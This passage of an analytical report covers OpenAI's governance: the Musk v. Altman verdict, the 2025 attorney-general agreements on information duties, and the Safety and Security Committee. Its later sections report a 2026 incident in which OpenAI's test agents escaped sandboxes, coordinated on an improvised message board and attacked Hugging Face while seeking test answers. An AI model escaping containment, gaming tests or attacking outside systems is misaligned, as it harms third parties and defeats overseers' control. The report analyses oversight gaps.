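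These were good answers to the points they addressed. But in the published accounts of their testimony, neither Coates nor Hemel responded to what Schizer had said about false statements on safety reviews or about information withheld from the board. Hemel's point about control is the most relevant, but only slightly. A charity may have every legal power over its subsidiary and use none of them because its directors do not know what the subsidiary is doing.

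This was not a concession, since OpenAI disputed the facts through Altman's own testimony. Musk's claims did not require the jury to decide whether Altman had kept the directors informed, so OpenAI had little reason to spend its limited trial time on the question. It would also have been hard to find an expert willing to testify that boards may tolerate false reports.

Gonzalez Rogers also repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence about AI safety in general, and she would not let the lawyers respond to jurors' questions about it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). She said that whether AI might harm humanity could be the subject of a federal trial one day, but "that is not this trial".

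The evidence about the board served mostly to attack Altman's credibility. In his closing argument, Molo told jurors that the defendants "absolutely need you to believe Sam Altman", according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy replied that the documents and every other important witness supported Altman, and that nobody supported Musk.

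### The verdict of May 18

The jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). They could therefore decide the case without believing Altman about anything.

Musk filed his suit in August 2024. OpenAI had to show that the alleged harm occurred before August 5, 2021 for the first claim, August 5, 2022 for the second and November 14, 2021 for the third, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. OpenAI replied that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019. It also had Musk's public comment from September 2020 that OpenAI was "essentially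 captured by Microsoft", which weakened his claim that he learned of the problem later.

The jury's verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed the claims from the bench, citing "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding. She said a brief written ruling would follow. Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because when his time to sue ran out was a question of fact, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. If he won the appeal, the most likely result would be another trial about the terms of his gifts.

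Both sides overstated the result. Musk called it a "calendar technicality" and said there was no question that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, although no jury had found that. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, called it a "substantive" decision, and the jury did have to weigh evidence about what Musk knew. But his claim to reporters that the jurors had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts", reported in Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), goes well beyond the questions they answered.

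The jury concluded that Musk's complaint was about events that had happened by about 2021, while most of the directors' complaints were about 2022 and 2023. The finding that Musk waited too long therefore has no bearing on whether Altman kept ChatGPT from the board, or on whether the directors should have done more about it.

The trial still left a far better public record than the review did. The jury heard Altman, Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley testify under oath, in person or on video, and lawyers could confront witnesses with emails and notes that OpenAI would not have published voluntarily. A court considering the question of oversight would have plenty of evidence to start from, but it would have to make its own findings because the Oakland trial produced none on that question.

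### Who could have brought the right case

A claim that Altman withheld information, or that the directors failed to monitor him, belongs first to OpenAI's nonprofit, whose board would have to authorise the suit. By March 2024 that board had declared its full confidence in Altman and reappointed him as a director, so a suit against him was very unlikely.

In California, a single director can also sue. Toner and McCauley could have tried this while on the board, but both resigned after Altman's return. Under *Turner v. Victoria*, a director who sues and then loses the board seat can continue the suit, but the ruling would probably not help someone who sued after leaving. D'Angelo stayed on the board and was the only outside director from before the dismissal who could still have sued, but he seems to have accepted the review's outcome.

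A suit by Toner or McCauley would have carried its own risk, because they would have had to explain when they first doubted Altman and what they did about it. A defendant would have quoted Toner's remark that she was used to an uninformed board.

That left the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could sue without a board seat or a restricted gift. They could also have demanded documents that readers of WilmerHale's findings never saw. In 2025 they negotiated conditions on OpenAI's restructuring instead of suing over what the old board knew.

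## OpenAI since 2025: information duties agreed with attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a business that has shareholders but must also pursue a stated mission. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and a 26% stake in it. OpenAI's original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

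The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed OpenAI to change that plan, then set conditions for not opposing the new one. California's conditions are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement between OpenAI and Attorney General Rob Bonta dated October 27. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced a parallel statement of no objection the next day.

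### Who has to be told what

These are the main California terms on information:

| Who receives it | What they receive | From whom, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Chair of the Safety and Security Committee | Everything the company's board regularly receives, anything else that board receives on AI safety and security, and the right to observe all its board and committee meetings | The company, when its own board gets it |
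| The nonprofit | Requests to approve major changes, including to the company's mission or governance guidelines | The company, before it acts |
| California's attorney general | Written notice, with all material facts, of a change in the company's control, its mission, the nonprofit's special voting shares or either headquarters' location | The nonprofit, at least 21 days before it consents |
| California's attorney general | Notice of material changes to the committee's authority | The nonprofit, in advance |
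| California's attorney general | Meetings, with "timely information" about operations and progress towards the mission | Senior company managers every quarter, and some nonprofit directors twice a year |
| The public | A report on progress towards the mission | The company, at least once a year |

Delaware's terms are nearly the same as California's. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by advocates who criticised the restructuring, compares the two sets clause by clause. The only difference it records in the 21-day notice requirement is that OpenAI need not notify Delaware of a move of headquarters.

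The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, and its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board. The company must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. The committee can also halt a model's release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it.

Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter thought the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had. He testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had formally asked for delays twice, and that its questions had held up other models, without any pushback. So the committee does use its powers, although OpenAI has not explained when or why.

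A committee can't halt a release it hasn't heard about. In 2024 Peters reported that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for "major model releases", but the memorandum has no schedule for these briefings. A schedule would be less necessary if managers needed the committee's approval before releasing a model. However, according to Stokel-Walker, the final decision belongs to the chief executive or a delegate under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging whether models are safe to release. OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders can't tell whether managers must wait for the committee's consent or may launch a model unless the committee overrules the decision in time.

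### The old complaints under the new terms

These terms might not have brought ChatGPT to the directors' attention in November 2022. Staff expected so little of it that a manager could honestly have concluded that it was neither a major release nor an action "relating to safety and security", a phrase the memorandum does not define. Kolter's right to information depends on what the company's board receives, so it wouldn't have helped if Altman had told none of that board's members.

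The committee might not have authority over a test like the one of GPT-4 in India. It oversees safety practices at OpenAI and its "controlled affiliates", and Microsoft, which apparently ran the test, isn't one. The committee could reasonably treat giving Microsoft the model as OpenAI's own act, but the wording leaves this unclear.

The terms would help more against a false report. The company must give the nonprofit reasonable access to its research and employees, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. A director who doubted the chief executive's account of a safety review could ask the people who did it. This access also partly fills the gap in directors' rights to inspect a subsidiary's files.

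The memorandum requires conflict-of-interest policies and an audit and risk committee of independent directors, but the committee is at the company rather than the nonprofit. The memorandum does not require anyone to tell the nonprofit's board what the chief executive owns. Kolter may attend the audit committee's meetings, so he could learn of a stake like Altman's in Helion if the committee discussed it. The company's board decides which of its members are independent.

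### Two boards with mostly the same members

Nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. This helps keep the foundation's directors informed, because those nine receive the company's board papers directly. Altman is the only executive among the directors, whereas executives held half the board's seats in late 2023.

The disadvantage is that directors on both boards supervise themselves. Ellen Aprill, the nonprofit tax specialist, told Stokel-Walker that for these directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." To address this, the agreements require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety and security matters. Directors on both boards must also take annual training in their duties from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

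Both attorneys general also required a second director, besides Kolter, who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had a year to comply. On September 9, 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board and the Safety and Security Committee. He is also a nonvoting observer on the company's board, although the memorandum guarantees that role only to the committee's chair.

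In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 15% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control of AI over three years. He wrote that his joining neither endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's safety practices. Someone with that view is unlikely to get used to being uninformed, as Helen Toner said she had. A second observer also makes the committee less dependent on one part-time director noticing what information is missing. Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but the committee is hard to judge this way because most of what it receives and decides is private.

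### The critics' one-year assessment

*OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site, graded OpenAI about a year after the deal. It appears to come from EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups. The coalition had urged Bonta in May 2026 to revisit the agreement, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The site concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It criticizes the overlapping boards and suggests that Christiano's appointment may have been a public relations move.

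The site also accuses OpenAI of self-dealing. One example is a contract with the chip company Cerebras, signed about two months after the memorandum, when Altman, Greg Brockman and Adam D'Angelo all held Cerebras shares. "Self-dealing" is too strong without evidence of whether disinterested directors knew the facts and approved the contract. But D'Angelo's stake matters because his colleagues might otherwise have considered him disinterested.

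Not For Private Gain is also an advocacy group, but its assessment is more useful because it goes term by term. In November 2025, its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan. In its September 2026 report, finished before Christiano's appointment, the group rates OpenAI compliant on the committee's power to halt releases, but only presumes that the meetings with the attorneys general take place, since nothing about them is public.

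The report rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on resources because it found no public sign that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. This is probably the critics' best point, since a part-time director with a right to every document still needs someone to read them. The report also found that OpenAI had not updated the Preparedness Framework since April 2025, so an employee who consulted the framework would not have learned that a committee of the nonprofit could stop a release.

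OpenAI says the committee provides independent oversight at board level. The board's chair, Bret Taylor, made that position somewhat less clear at the trial when he called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and the company the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". But he was answering a question about safety research staff, so the remark is weak evidence of how he sees the committee.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

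In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills in environments that were supposed to have no internet access. Software agents running on the models found a way out, shared discoveries on an improvised message board, and attacked Hugging Face while looking for answers to their test. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

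OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's technical report and press coverage together show how far the news travelled, and when:

| 2026 | What happened | Who is known to have heard |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents used the message board and reached the internet | An internal team |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff, who decided the test need not stop |
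| July 5 | OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage, and later resumed testing | Security leaders, who did not understand the message board's significance |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unknown party | The public |
| July 19–20 | An alert led OpenAI to link its models to the attack | Security staff, who reported to "executive leadership" during the response |
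| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its role | The public |
| July 24 | A spokesperson said the Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review | The committee, by this date at the latest |

The June entry comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and the last from Fortune (2026).

Some executives may have been warned earlier. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed top executives, worried that nobody was monitoring the models properly during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move as quickly as possible to keep releases on schedule.

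### When the committee and the attorneys general learned of it

There seems to be no public record of when anyone told the committee, or whether it had heard about the earlier escapes. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose this in its first annual report.

It is also unclear when the attorneys general learned of it. Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). That could mean OpenAI called him before it told the public, or that his staff read the announcement on July 21. There is no public date for when Delaware's attorney general learned of it.

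California Attorney General Bonta later served a subpoena on OpenAI, at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 he sued both the foundation and the company. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. If that is true, the promised meetings did not give Bonta the information he needed, although OpenAI could have briefed him promptly in July and still resisted handing over documents in September.

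None of the information terms clearly required OpenAI to report the break-in to the committee or to Bonta. The 21-day notice covers changes in control, mission, shares and headquarters. The next quarterly meeting might have been weeks away. Kolter was entitled to any safety information the company's board received, but only after the board had received it.

The committee's powers were better suited to the incident than its rights to information were. It oversees model development as well as release, so it could probably have ordered the tests to stop even though the model was for internal use. But it would have needed to know about them. A safety committee might well have wanted to hear beforehand about the decision to resume testing in July. The people handling the incident did not realise how serious it was, though, and no sensible rule would send every decision by on-call staff to the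 directors.

This makes the directors hard to sue under *Caremark*. Unlike the directors of Blue Bell, they had a standing committee for this risk, and there is no public evidence that the warnings reached them. The executives are more exposed to liability. If they received the employees' emails and deliberately kept a serious danger from the committee, that could breach their duty to report upward under *McDonald's*. They would answer that they honestly thought the monitoring was adequate.

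The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies instead on the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. A *Caremark* plaintiff would have to allege that the signs were ignored, because only ignoring them could be bad faith.

OpenAI has conceded that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. Its monitoring system now pages staff about dangerous behaviour, and for the most severe alerts they should pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI's technical report also describes a new four-part protocol that covers what triggers an escalation, how it proceeds, which teams respond, and who can stop or restart a test. These changes should get bad news to managers much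 faster, but no part of the protocol, as described, requires managers to pass it on to the committee.

### A written duty compared with the duty of candour

The main difference between a written duty and the general duty of candour is that a breach of a written duty is easier to prove. Bonta's office could show that OpenAI missed the 21-day deadline just by comparing two dates. It might still have to argue about whether a notice contained "all material facts", but an incomplete notice does not count as filed, so OpenAI has a reason to err on the side of including more.

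Proving a breach of candour requires far more proof. The challenger must show what the executive knew or should have known, that the fact was material, and usually that the directors didn't already know it. The last point was enough to overturn the ruling against Richard Grasso.

Few parties can enforce the written terms. Only OpenAI and California's attorney general are parties to the memorandum, which sends disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court and sets no penalty. The committee's approval right depends on a separate contract between the company and the nonprofit. If the company broke that contract, the nonprofit's board would normally decide whether to sue, and nine of that board's eleven members also sit on the company's board. Kolter or Christiano might be able to sue alone under California's rule on who may enforce a charitable trust.

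Bonta promised not to oppose the restructuring on condition that OpenAI had omitted no facts material to his review. If it did omit any, he could argue that the promise no longer binds him, which could have much larger consequences than a late notice.

The general duty covers facts that nobody thought to list, but it leaves executives to judge what is material, and the old board thought Altman had judged this wrongly. The written terms remove that judgment for the listed events but still require it in interpreting phrases such as "timely" and "related to safety and security". An executive might also mistakenly treat the list as complete, even though the memorandum restates the directors' duties under Delaware law and reserves all of the attorney general's rights.

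Another clause could require managers to tell the committee within a day whenever a model reaches a network that its test environment should block. OpenAI says a team saw this happen in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A clause about "serious incidents" would have been much less useful, because the security leaders who dealt with the July outage did not realise they were facing a serious incident.
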